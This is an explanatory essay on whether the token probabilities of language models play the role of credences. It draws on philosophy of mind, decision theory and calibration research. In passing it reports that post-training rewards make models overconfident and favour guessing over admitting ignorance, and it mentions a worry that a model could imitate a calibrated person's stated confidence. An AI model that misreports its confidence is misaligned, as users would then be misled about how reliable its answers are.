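# Do language model probabilities play the role of credences?

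## Degrees of belief and the probabilities inside a language model

A credence, or degree of belief, is how confident a person is that something is true. Philosophers usually express it as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who feels about 70% sure that it will rain has a credence of about 0.7 in the proposition that it will rain. A proposition is something that a declarative sentence can express, and it can be true or false. Philosophers, economists and psychologists use credences to explain how people reason and choose when they are uncertain.

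At each step, a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Researchers who test these systems often treat these probabilities as the model's confidence in its answers. Whether they are right depends on what a credence is and what the model's probabilities are.

### Credence, chance and accuracy

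The word "belief" is too coarse for much of what people want to describe. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. After reading about new problems with reactor design, she still believes fusion is viable, but less firmly. Credences capture both the difference between her two beliefs and the change in one of them, which are lost if the only options are belief, disbelief and suspended judgment.

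Numbers can describe the physicist's confidence even though there are no numbers in the physicist's head. Titelbaum compares this with temperature. Gas molecules carry no numbers either, but the scale is useful because heat comes in amounts. Confidence seems to come in amounts too, though perhaps not very exact ones. For example, there may be no fact about whether someone's credence in rain is 0.70 or 0.71.

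A credence of 0.7 in rain differs from a belief that the chance of rain is 70%. The 0.7 measures how strongly a person believes it will rain, while the 70% is part of what she believes. For example, if you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, you are certain that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. Your credence in heads should still be 0.5.

Credence also differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) quotes researchers who compare language models to students in an exam. Two students who tick the same box get the same mark, but their credences differ if one is sure of the answer and the other is not.

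### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as an example. On a deliberately simple version of the view, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the state to end, and that leads to wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it. These causes and effects make up the functional role of pain. A certain kind of neural activity may play this role in humans, while something quite different may play it in an imaginary Martian with a silicon brain. Philosophers call the state that plays the role in a given system the role's realiser, and the possibility of different realisers in different systems multiple realisation.

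Functionalism differs from behaviourism, the older attempt to define mental states by outward behaviour alone, because it defines a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. A man who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he likes getting wet. His belief would lead him to carry it only if he also wanted to stay dry, so the belief can't be defined by umbrella-carrying alone. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis set out a way to define mental states that depend on one another in this way. His method takes all of a theory's claims about how mental states arise from stimuli, affect one another and cause behaviour, and replaces each mental word with a variable. The result is a claim that there are some states, x, y and z, that stand in these relations. Any system with such states has the mental states in question.

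On a functionalist view, a credence is a state that responds to evidence, guides inference and weights options in action. The view leaves open whether that state is realised in neurons or computer chips. Keeling and Street note that for models and humans to have the same kind of credence, credences must at least be multiply realisable, meaning that different physical systems can have them. They add that the simplest way to meet this condition is to accept functionalism about credences and hold that the relevant functional states are computational. Neither assumption implies that models feel anything, since a person can accept functionalism about belief and reject it about sensation.

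Many economists use "credence" in a weaker sense, for a quantity that a theorist works out from a person's choices, with no claim about what goes on inside the person. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean something stronger, an internal state that helps cause what the model does. These researchers hope that a model's confidence will give insight into its processing, and a quantity that has no causal role in that processing could not do so.

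### From text to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the string DEEPSEEK, which may enter a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them using the other tokens in the text. It then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary from the output of the last layer. A logit can be any real number, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

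A function known as softmax then converts logits into probabilities. If token *k* has logit *x<sub>k</sub>* and the vocabulary holds *N* tokens, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the tokens in the same order. Dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words and the text "So long and thanks for":

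| Next word | Logit | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The logits are the same in every column, but a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top word and a high one spreads it almost evenly. This is a problem for reading credences off the output, because a user can raise the probability of "all" from 0.27 to 0.95 by changing the temperature, without changing anything the model has learned. Keeling and Street think the least arbitrary choice is the temperature at which developers trained the model, typically 1. That seems reasonable, so token probabilities below are at temperature 1 unless otherwise stated.

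To produce text, the system draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, a process called sampling. After the question "Who directed Fight Club?" the first draw might give "David" and the second "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "David" has probability 0.8 after the question, and "Fincher" has 0.9 after the question plus "David", the whole answer has probability 0.72. The reader sees only the tokens that were drawn, so they can't tell from the text whether an answer had a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

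### What training rewards

Developers build a chatbot in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, a measure called cross-entropy loss. If the next token is "all", a model that gave it a probability of 0.44 has a loss of about 0.82, and one that gave it 0.08 has a loss of about 2.53. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights to reduce such losses.

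This penalty favours probabilities that match frequencies. Suppose that texts of a certain kind continue with one word 70% of the time and with another word 30% of the time. A model that gives the first word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. The average loss rises to 0.76 if the model gives that word 0.9, and to 1.39 if it gives it 0.99, because the loss is then much larger whenever the second word appears.

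Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, usually with the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning or related methods, which make rewarded responses more probable. The reward may reflect which of two responses people preferred or, for mathematics and similar tasks, whether the final answer was correct.

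A reward for correct answers affects probabilities very differently. If a question has two candidate answers, which are right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a model that samples them in those proportions is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always gives the more likely answer is right 70% of the time. So the reward pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, even though the evidence for it has not improved. If "I don't know" earns nothing, as in most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

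### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she announced an 80% chance of rain, about 30% of the days for which she announced 30%, and likewise for her other forecasts. Researchers often measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.1. If the model had instead given its overall accuracy, 0.65, as its confidence every time, its accuracy would be the same and its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence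 would no longer help anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

Base models tend to do well on this measure. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) link this to the pretraining loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its top answer has a probability of 70%, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and a long training run should make such an easy improvement. They tested this idea in more than 650 evaluations. For each question, they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning before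 answering.

Many models that had gone through post-training were overconfident in these tests. The most informative comparison was between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version that developers had trained further on example responses, with cross-entropy loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of responses, one of them marked as better), was much worse calibrated. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the change of objective harms calibration more than the conversational style does.

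Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They gave multiple-choice questions to six open-weight models, each in a base and a post-trained version, and used the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points, even without the usual chat formatting. The formatting added another 2.7 points to calibration error. In the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, accuracy rose from 49% to 57% while calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.38.

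Reinforcement learning does not have to make models overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a training method that rewards calibration as well as correctness, and that improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the usual decline in calibration to developers' habit of measuring accuracy but not calibration.

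Calibration, though, is neither necessary nor sufficient for having credences. Overconfident people have badly calibrated credences, and a printed table of how often it rains in each month may be perfectly calibrated without having any credences.

### Tokens and propositions

The probability of 0.44 for "all" after "So long and thanks for" is an estimate of how a piece of text continues, not a degree of confidence that something is the case. The two often go together because people write many true things, and a model that predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is" has learned a fact about France. But a good predictor of human writing should also give "brains" a high probability after "Humans use only ten percent of their", because the myth is popular, even if the system had every means of telling that the sentence is false.

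A model asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" might give "Yes" a probability of 0.75. Keeling and Street object to reading this as 75% confidence that Fincher directed the film, because the number is still the probability of a token. "Sure" and "absolutely" would express the same answer but have their own probabilities, and rewording the question can change all of these numbers while the proposition stays the same. More careful methods, such as adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative answers or looking for a measure of confidence in the model's internal activity, each need some reason to think that the resulting number is the model's confidence in the proposition.

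A language model may still learn to track how likely things are in the world, because doing so helps it predict what people write. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a system only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens, which they call the redescription fallacy. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Softmax supplies only probabilities for the next token, and a probability of 0.75 that a particular token comes next is different from a credence of 0.75 that a particular person directed a film.

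## What a state must do to count as a credence

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an early and influential account of what credences do. He took the degree of a belief to be a causal property of the belief, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected the idea that the degree of a belief is the strength of a feeling, because people have hardly any feeling about the things they are surest of.

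In one of Ramsey's examples, a traveller at a crossroads has picked a road she thinks is probably correct. She sees someone across the fields and could go over to ask. Whether she does depends on the length of the detour, how much time she would lose on the wrong road and how confident she is. Suppose she would lose 30 minutes on the wrong road and would detour for at most 6 minutes to ask. Her credence that she is on the correct road is then 1 − 6/30, or 0.8, because a 20% risk of losing 30 minutes is as bad as a certain loss of 6.

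Ramsey proposed, as a law of psychology, that people multiply the goods and bads that depend on a proposition by a fraction, which is their degree of belief in it. As Elliott points out in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), this means that beliefs cause preferences, so Ramsey was not claiming that beliefs are just preferences.

Bets provide a tidier measure than detours. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, uses a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If your credence in rain is *x*, the expected payoff is *x* × £1 + (1 − *x*) × £0, or £*x*. So if you would pay at most 80p for the bet, your credence is 0.8. This works only if money matters to you in proportion to its amount. To avoid that assumption, decision theorists replace sums of money with utilities, numbers for how much a person values each outcome:

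$$P(\text{rain}) = \frac{U(\text{bet}) - U(£0)}{U(£1) - U(£0)}$$

Suppose a bet pays you £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the value you place on the bet lies two thirds of the way from the value of nothing to the value of £1, your credence in rain is 2/3.

### Lewis and the man called Karl

A credence has causes as well as effects, and David Lewis's account covers both. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. He then asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wants to know what makes it true that Karl has one set of beliefs rather than another, not how we could find out in practice.

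Lewis answers that Karl's beliefs and desires are those that best fit a common-sense theory of persons. He lists six principles of this theory, two of which bear directly on credence. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out using decision theory, so that whatever Karl does has the highest expected utility of the options open to him. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl's beliefs be roughly those that a reasonable way of learning would produce from the evidence he has had over his life. These can include mistaken beliefs. If everyone around Karl has always told him that humans use only ten percent of their brains, an interpreter following the principle has reason to give him a high credence in the myth.

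Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour, including his speech, and then to work out what his words mean. He thought that starting from the sentences Karl is disposed to utter puts too much weight on language and too little on what else Karl does. Almost all of a language model's behaviour consists of producing text, but text in which a model reports its confidence still differs from text in which it chooses an option.

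### Updating, inference and action

Probability theory and decision theory make it possible to put each part of this role in a form that an experiment can test.

Updating is the move from a prior credence, held before some evidence arrives, to a posterior credence, held afterwards. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the standard rule is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

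Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.1 that a patient has an infection. A test comes back positive in 90% of people who have the infection and in 10% of people who don't. After a positive result, her credence should be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. A second positive result should raise it to 0.9, if the two tests' errors are independent. A lenient experiment checks only that confidence moves in the right direction. A stricter one measures the prior and the two conditional probabilities separately, and checks that the posterior is about what Bayes' theorem gives. Confidence should also not change when the new information is irrelevant.

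In inference, confidence in premises constrains confidence in conclusions. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 that Anna caught the 9:10 train and 0.8 that the 9:10 stops at York. The two claims together entail that Anna caught a train that stops at York, so your credence in that conclusion should be at least 0.7. (The most that can go wrong is the sum of the two doubts, 0.1 and 0.2.) Where the premises support a conclusion without entailing it, the rule is

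$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

For example, you might give Anna a 0.9 chance of reaching York by noon if the train stops there and 0.1 if it doesn't. If your credence that it stops is 0.8, your credence that she will be there by noon should be 0.74. If an announcement then lowers your credence that the train stops to 0.3, the 0.74 should fall to 0.34.

To find out whether confidence in a premise shapes confidence in a conclusion, an experimenter has to change the first and see whether the second changes too. Such a change is better evidence of inference than a coherent set of numbers, because someone may have copied them all from a coherent source, in which case nothing links one number to another.

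A person choosing between options weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a value of -1 and getting soaked has a value of -5. Carrying the umbrella is worth it if the probability of rain is above 1/5, so someone with a credence of 0.3 should take it. If she changes into old clothes, so that getting soaked has a value of only -2, the threshold rises to 1/2 and she should leave the umbrella at home, although she is as confident of rain as before. A person who always takes an umbrella when she is more than 25% confident of rain would choose correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second, because she acts on her confidence without weighing it against the stakes. An experiment has to vary the stakes as well as the confidence to distinguish her from someone who does weigh them.

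Few people would pass the strict versions of these tests. Jackson notes in *The Cognitive Science of Credence* that epistemologists once took credences to obey the probability axioms by definition, but that most now accept that real people's credences can be incoherent, vague and irrational. Someone who is 75% confident that it will rain and 75% confident that it won't has made a mistake, but she still has credences. So we shouldn't require a language model to match the formulas exactly either.

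### One state for all three

To count as a credence, the same state must update, contribute to inferences and guide choices, rather than a different state filling each role. Lewis's method of definition, described earlier, requires one state to have both the specified causes and the specified effects (*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, 1972).

Suppose a mechanic tells the physicist who trusts her brakes that the pads are badly worn. If her confidence in the brakes is a credence, the warning should lower it, and the lower confidence should make her doubt that she would arrive safely and lead her to take the train. Now suppose the warning affects only a state that produces worried remarks, while a different state, which the warning never reaches, controls whether she drives. She tells her friends that the brakes may fail, then drives to work as usual, with no wish to die. In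 that case, neither state is clearly her credence that the brakes will work.

The single state can be a pattern spread across millions of neurons or many layers of a network, as long as evidence changes it and those changes affect inference and choice. Agreement between two measurements does not show that they measure the same state. Two clocks may agree because their owner set both by the same radio signal, but moving the hands of one does not affect the other. To find out whether a state that tracks evidence also guides choice, a researcher has to alter the state itself and see whether the choice changes.

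### The monk who wants nothing

Many philosophers doubt that credences are so closely tied to action. The best-known attack is Eriksson and Hájek's *What are degrees of belief?* (2007). The paper targets a common way of arguing that a rational person's credences must obey the laws of probability. Anyone who argues this way must first say what credences are, then show that they ought to be probabilities. Eriksson and Hájek examine and reject the main proposals: that credences are betting behaviour, that betting behaviour measures them, and that preferences and decision-making define them.

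Their most famous counterexample is a Zen Buddhist monk who believes that Mount Everest stands across the valley from him and that K2 does not. But he is indifferent among all things, so he would not prefer a bet on Everest to a bet on K2, or either bet to no bet. If such a monk is possible, it seems that a person can have credences without preferences.

More ordinary cases also show that credences are distinct from choices. Someone may refuse a favourable bet because she dislikes risk or thinks gambling is wrong. Jackson repeats an example from the philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, who observe that many people would rather leave the room than brush a cockroach off their desk, although they know that cockroaches are harmless. An observer who inferred their credences from their behaviour would conclude that they expect the insect to hurt them.

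Eriksson and Hájek proposed leaving "degree of belief" undefined, as a primitive concept on which the best theory of rational belief and decision rests. Sciences do use undefined concepts, and without a definition there is nothing for counterexamples to refute. But the proposal gives little help with an unfamiliar system. We can assume that humans have credences and theorise from there, whereas the dispute about language models is over whether they have credences at all. Settling it would probably require looking for the connections with evidence and choice that the theory describes, and treating them as signs of a credence instead of as its definition. Jackson reports that Hájek no longer holds that credence is primitive.

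### Elliott's reply

Elliott accepts that the monk is possible but argues that the example refutes much less than it seems to. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences but no desires. If winning £1 is worth no more to Zee than winning nothing, a bet on Everest has the same value for him whether his credence in Everest is 0.1 or 0.9. So Zee and Zed have the same preferences, and nobody could tell from their actual preferences how their credences differ. Elliott adds that the difficulty would remain even if total indifference were impossible, because other patterns of preference also fit more than one set of credences.

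Elliott thinks the example refutes only the claim that a person's preferences at a given time always determine her credences at that time. He doubts that many of the philosophers being criticized believed this. Ramsey treated beliefs as causes of preferences, and Lewis could infer Karl's credences from his evidence as well as his choices.

But evidence can't distinguish Zee from Zed either if they have lived the same kind of life and seen the same things. Asking what they would prefer after learning something new, as Lewis suggested in a later paper, doesn't help, because they would still be indifferent to everything. Elliott proposes asking what they would prefer if they kept their credences and acquired desires. Suppose Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.7 and Zed's is 0.4, and both come to value tea at 1 and a biscuit at 0.7. The credences they already had would now lead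 to different preferences, since Zee would be indifferent between a biscuit and a bet that pays tea if the mountain is Everest, while Zed would prefer the biscuit.

Elliott generalises this with a transparent robot called Robo. Engineers built Robo to follow a decision theory and put two compartments in its head, one labelled "bel" and the other "des". Many combinations of settings lead to the same behaviour, so an investigator cannot tell what Robo believes just by watching what it does. But she can hold "bel" in one setting, run through every setting of "des" and record the resulting preferences, then do the same for the other settings of "bel". On any theory close to expected utility theory, two different sets of credences should produce different records, because any two sets would lead to different preferences when combined with some desires, as with the tea and the biscuit. Each setting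 of "bel" therefore gets a unique interpretation.

Elliott thinks that guiding preferences is the most important role of a credence, but not the only one. As the philosopher David Christensen pointed out, confidence also has effects that don't involve weighing pros and cons. An athlete may perform badly because she expects to fail, and someone may come across well because she expects people to like her. Elliott also accepts that any good definition of credence should refer to evidence. He illustrates his view with a toy example in which three roles have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and guiding preferences is like the role with a weight of 3. A state qualifies if the weights of the roles it plays add up to at least 4 and no other state has a higher total. It must therefore play the role with a weight of 3, since the other two add up to only 3, but it must also play at least one of the others.

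One of Elliott's reasons is that the link with preferences explains why credences have numbers. One credence can be twice as strong as another because differences in utility can be in a ratio of two to one, and Elliott thinks nothing else explains this as well. This is a good reason to give preferences a special place in measuring credences, but it is less clear that a state must guide preferences to be a credence.

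Elliott's other reason is an intuition that a child who has every reason to think there is no werewolf in the closet, but acts as if there were one, seems to be confident that there is one. He concludes that when behaviour and evidence conflict, we judge what someone believes by their behaviour. The cockroach example suggests the opposite, since there we trust what people know over what they do. The child, too, may simply be frightened of something she doesn't believe in. Because these intuitions conflict, it is uncertain exactly how much weight to give behaviour and how much to give evidence.

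### Systems without preferences

The dispute over the monk affects what could count as a credence in a machine. If a credence must actually guide choices, neither the monk nor a system without preferences has credences. Most people will find it hard to accept that the monk has none.

On Elliott's view, a system without preferences can have credences as long as it has states that would guide its choices in the right way if it acquired preferences. The monk passes because he has an ordinary human mind that could acquire desires. A barometer fails because, although its needle responds to air pressure, it could not acquire a desire, such as staying dry, for the needle's position to combine with in guiding a choice. This version of the requirement is easier to apply to a language model, because a researcher doesn't first have to show that the model wants anything. She can state the reward for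 a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one, change them, and see whether the model's confidence combines with them as it should. It remains open whether following stated rewards amounts to having desires or only imitates having them.

If credences need not guide action, whether a state counts as one depends on updating and inference. Language models then qualify more easily, but so does much other software. A spreadsheet that applies Bayes' theorem to a doctor's test results updates perfectly, and its cells constrain one another exactly as probability theory requires. Few people would say that the spreadsheet is 50% confident that the patient has an infection. Someone who drops action from the role therefore needs to explain what the spreadsheet lacks. They might reply that its numbers are about infections only because the doctor uses them that way, or that it handles too narrow a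 range of propositions to have beliefs. Either reply adds a condition that is not in the three-part role.

### Credences as beliefs about probability

On the usual view, the number in a credence measures how strongly a person believes something and is not part of what she believes. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold instead that a credence is an ordinary belief about how probable something is, and that belief itself does not come in degrees.

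By "probability," Buchanan and Dogramaci mean evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. Someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, can therefore truly believe that the probability of heads is 1/2, even though the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. To explain how two people with different evidence can still disagree about how likely rain is, Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that each of us should judge claims about probability, including other people's, by the evidence we ourselves have now.

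A common objection to the view that credences are beliefs about probability comes from the philosopher Jason Konek. In his example, Amy knows that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. A mathematical claim is either certain or impossible, so she knows that the evidential probability of the delivery (the probability an ideal reasoner with her evidence would give it) is 0 or 1. She can't do the mathematics, so she might sensibly have a credence of about 0.5, but she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, replies that Amy can accept the figure of 0.5 without believing it. To accept a claim is to rely on it for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether to wait at home, without being committed to its truth. This reply answers the objection by widening the view, since some credences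 may then be acceptances and not beliefs. Another objection is that young children and animals seem more confident of some things than of others, although they may have no concept of probability.

According to Lennertz, any view that treats credences as thoughts about probability must have those thoughts play the same functional role as credences. The tests of updating, inference and action therefore apply whether the degree belongs to the attitude or to its content, but where to look for the number depends on which view is right. If the degree belongs to the attitude, a language model's credence in rain would be a state that represents rain and varies in strength. If Buchanan and Dogramaci are right that it belongs to the content, the credence would be a state that represents rain as likely or unlikely, which is closer to what a model writes when someone asks how confident it is.

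### What a state does and what it ought to do

A broken heart valve is still a heart valve, and a mental state may likewise remain the same kind of state when it doesn't do its usual job. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis describes a man whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't mind it at all. Lewis wanted to allow that this man is in pain, though nothing in him plays the role of pain. Lewis proposed that the man is in pain because he is in the state that plays that role in a suitable population, normally other humans.

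Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends this to beliefs and desires. He gives a person's states the interpretation that works best for that person's kind as a whole, even if it fits the individual badly. Elliott similarly holds that a state is a credence if it plays the role in a typical, well-functioning human being, so what a person's beliefs ought to do matters more than what they actually do.

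"Ought" can refer to rationality as well as to normal functioning. The doctor ought to move from 0.1 to 0.5 because that is the rational response to the test, even if most doctors would overshoot. Ramsey moved towards this kind of reading in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*. He replaced his earlier psychological reading of probability with one on which probability is a condition for being consistent while acting to maximise expected utility. Many philosophers also hold that beliefs ought to be true, whatever their causes and effects. A system can fall short of these standards and still have credences, as people do.

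Normal functioning is harder to apply to language models than to people. Lewis thought the appropriate population for judging someone's state might be ours, since the concept is ours, or a natural kind, such as a species, to which the person belongs and in which he is not exceptional. For ordinary people, these are all the same group. A post-trained chatbot might be grouped with its own base model, with other chatbots or with neural networks in general, and these differ in how well their probabilities match the facts. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's overconfidence is a malfunction, since rewarding correct answers tends to produce it. Appealing to a population also helps only with exceptions. If one model's confidence fails to guide its choices but similar models' confidence does guide theirs, the exceptional model may have credences in the way that Lewis's madman has pain. If all of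 them fail in the same way, none can be said to have credences on the grounds that such states normally guide choices in its population.

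## Which state of the model could be the credence

A researcher could try to measure a language model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* in four ways. She could ask the model whether he did and read the probability it assigns to "Yes", ask the question a hundred times and count the answers, ask the model how confident it is, or search its internal activity for a measure of confidence. These methods can give different numbers, and any of them could fail to measure the credence, if the model has one.

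Keeling and Street make three claims about such measurements. Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. The attributions can't just be shorthand for facts about which token follows which, because researchers also describe models as confident about things other than text, such as who directed a film. Researchers also want more than useful numbers. Many of them want to build honest models, and worry that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if there is a further fact about how confident the model itself is.

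Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. The most promising argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do. For example, a model that navigates a simulated environment by typing "move left" and "move right", and can then describe the layout, may have degrees of confidence about where things are. But it may instead rely on statistical patterns in language that involve no such states.

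Their epistemic claim is that even if a model has credences, the usual measurements may not track them. If they don't, most statements about how confident models are would be false. How serious this problem is depends on the method of measurement.

### Building the assent ratio

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a recipe for turning token probabilities into credences, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and takes the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence in *p*:

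$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{Is it the case that } p?)$$

The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, because a model can also agree by answering "Yeah", "Indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So the second step adds up the probabilities of all the answers that express assent, including those that are several tokens long. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and the other affirmative answers together have 0.15, the assent probability *as(p)* is 0.6.

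That is still too low, because some of the remaining probability belongs to answers that neither affirm nor deny *p*, such as a statement that an AI model can't discuss the matter. The third step therefore adds up the probabilities of "No", "Never" and other denials to get a dissent probability, *ds(p)*, and compares assent with assent and dissent together:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

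If assent has a probability of 0.6 and dissent 0.2, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Listing every form of assent is laborious, so Hofweber and colleagues also suggest approximating the credence with only "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.18, the approximation is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.18), or about 0.71.

The definition allows a model's credences to be incoherent, because its credence in *p* and its credence in not-*p* come from separate questions and need not add up to 1. If they don't, Hofweber and colleagues count that as a failure of rationality, not as proof that the model has no credences. Most epistemologists take the same view of incoherence in people.

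### What the ratio leaves out

Dividing the probability of assent by that of assent plus dissent hides how often the model does either. If assent had a probability of 0.006 and dissent 0.002, the ratio would still be 0.75, although the model would almost always give some other kind of reply. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability outside the chosen categories "unexpressed mass" and treats it as a separate quantity. That seems wise, since a ratio based on 0.8% of the total probability deserves less trust than one based on 80%.

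It is harder to decide whether hedged answers, such as "I'm quite sure" or "I doubt it", should help determine the credence. Hofweber and colleagues exclude them so that they can ask whether a model's hedges fit its credences. A model that answers "I'm certain" with a credence of 0.6 has made a mistake, and the mistake would be harder to detect if such answers helped determine the credence. Keeling and Street reply that "probably" expresses an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does, so there is no good reason to ignore it. But they don't see how to include it either. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, these numbers measure how likely each word is, but the words also express different levels of confidence. Counting "probably" as, say, seven tenths of a "yes" would combine the two scales, but the choice of that fraction would need to be justified.

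The wording of the question matters too, and Keeling and Street object that picking one wording as the test is arbitrary. Averaging over many wordings would be less arbitrary, but it would still require an argument that the average is the model's confidence.

Temperature also changes the ratio. If only "Yes" and "No" count, dividing the logits by *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. Odds of 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1 (a ratio of 0.75) become 9 to 1 at 0.5 (a ratio of 0.90) and about 1.73 to 1 at 2 (a ratio of 0.63). Keeling and Street object that a model's credences, if it has any, should be in its weights and not depend on the temperature a user chooses. They propose using the training temperature. This works well for a base model, because training adjusted its weights only to make the probabilities at that temperature fit the text.

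### Counting repeated answers

A researcher can ask the model "Who directed *Fight Club*?" 100 times instead of reading its probabilities directly. If the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times, its confidence in Fincher is supposedly about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is supposedly about 0.4. This method doesn't require a list of possible answers in advance, and it works on commercial models whose owners don't reveal token probabilities.

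With enough samples, the frequencies of a model's answers approach its output probabilities, so anything that distorts the probabilities also distorts the frequencies. The sampling method can add further distortion. In top-*p* sampling, the system draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and one answer has a probability of 0.92, that answer will appear every time. Keeling and Street point out that a threshold of 1 avoids this, but they still see no positive reason to think that frequencies reveal credences.

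Research on calibration gives part of a reason. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually well calibrated when researchers group the models' answers by meaning. This is surprising because pretraining scores token predictions and never groups "Paris" with "It's Paris". They explain the result in three steps, but have fully proved only the first.

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over such groups if and only if a certain kind of adjustment can't reduce its loss. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every answer in the group the model gives the most probability, by an amount that depends on that probability. The next step is the earlier assumption, partly supported by theory, that a long training run finds such improvements if they are easy to learn.

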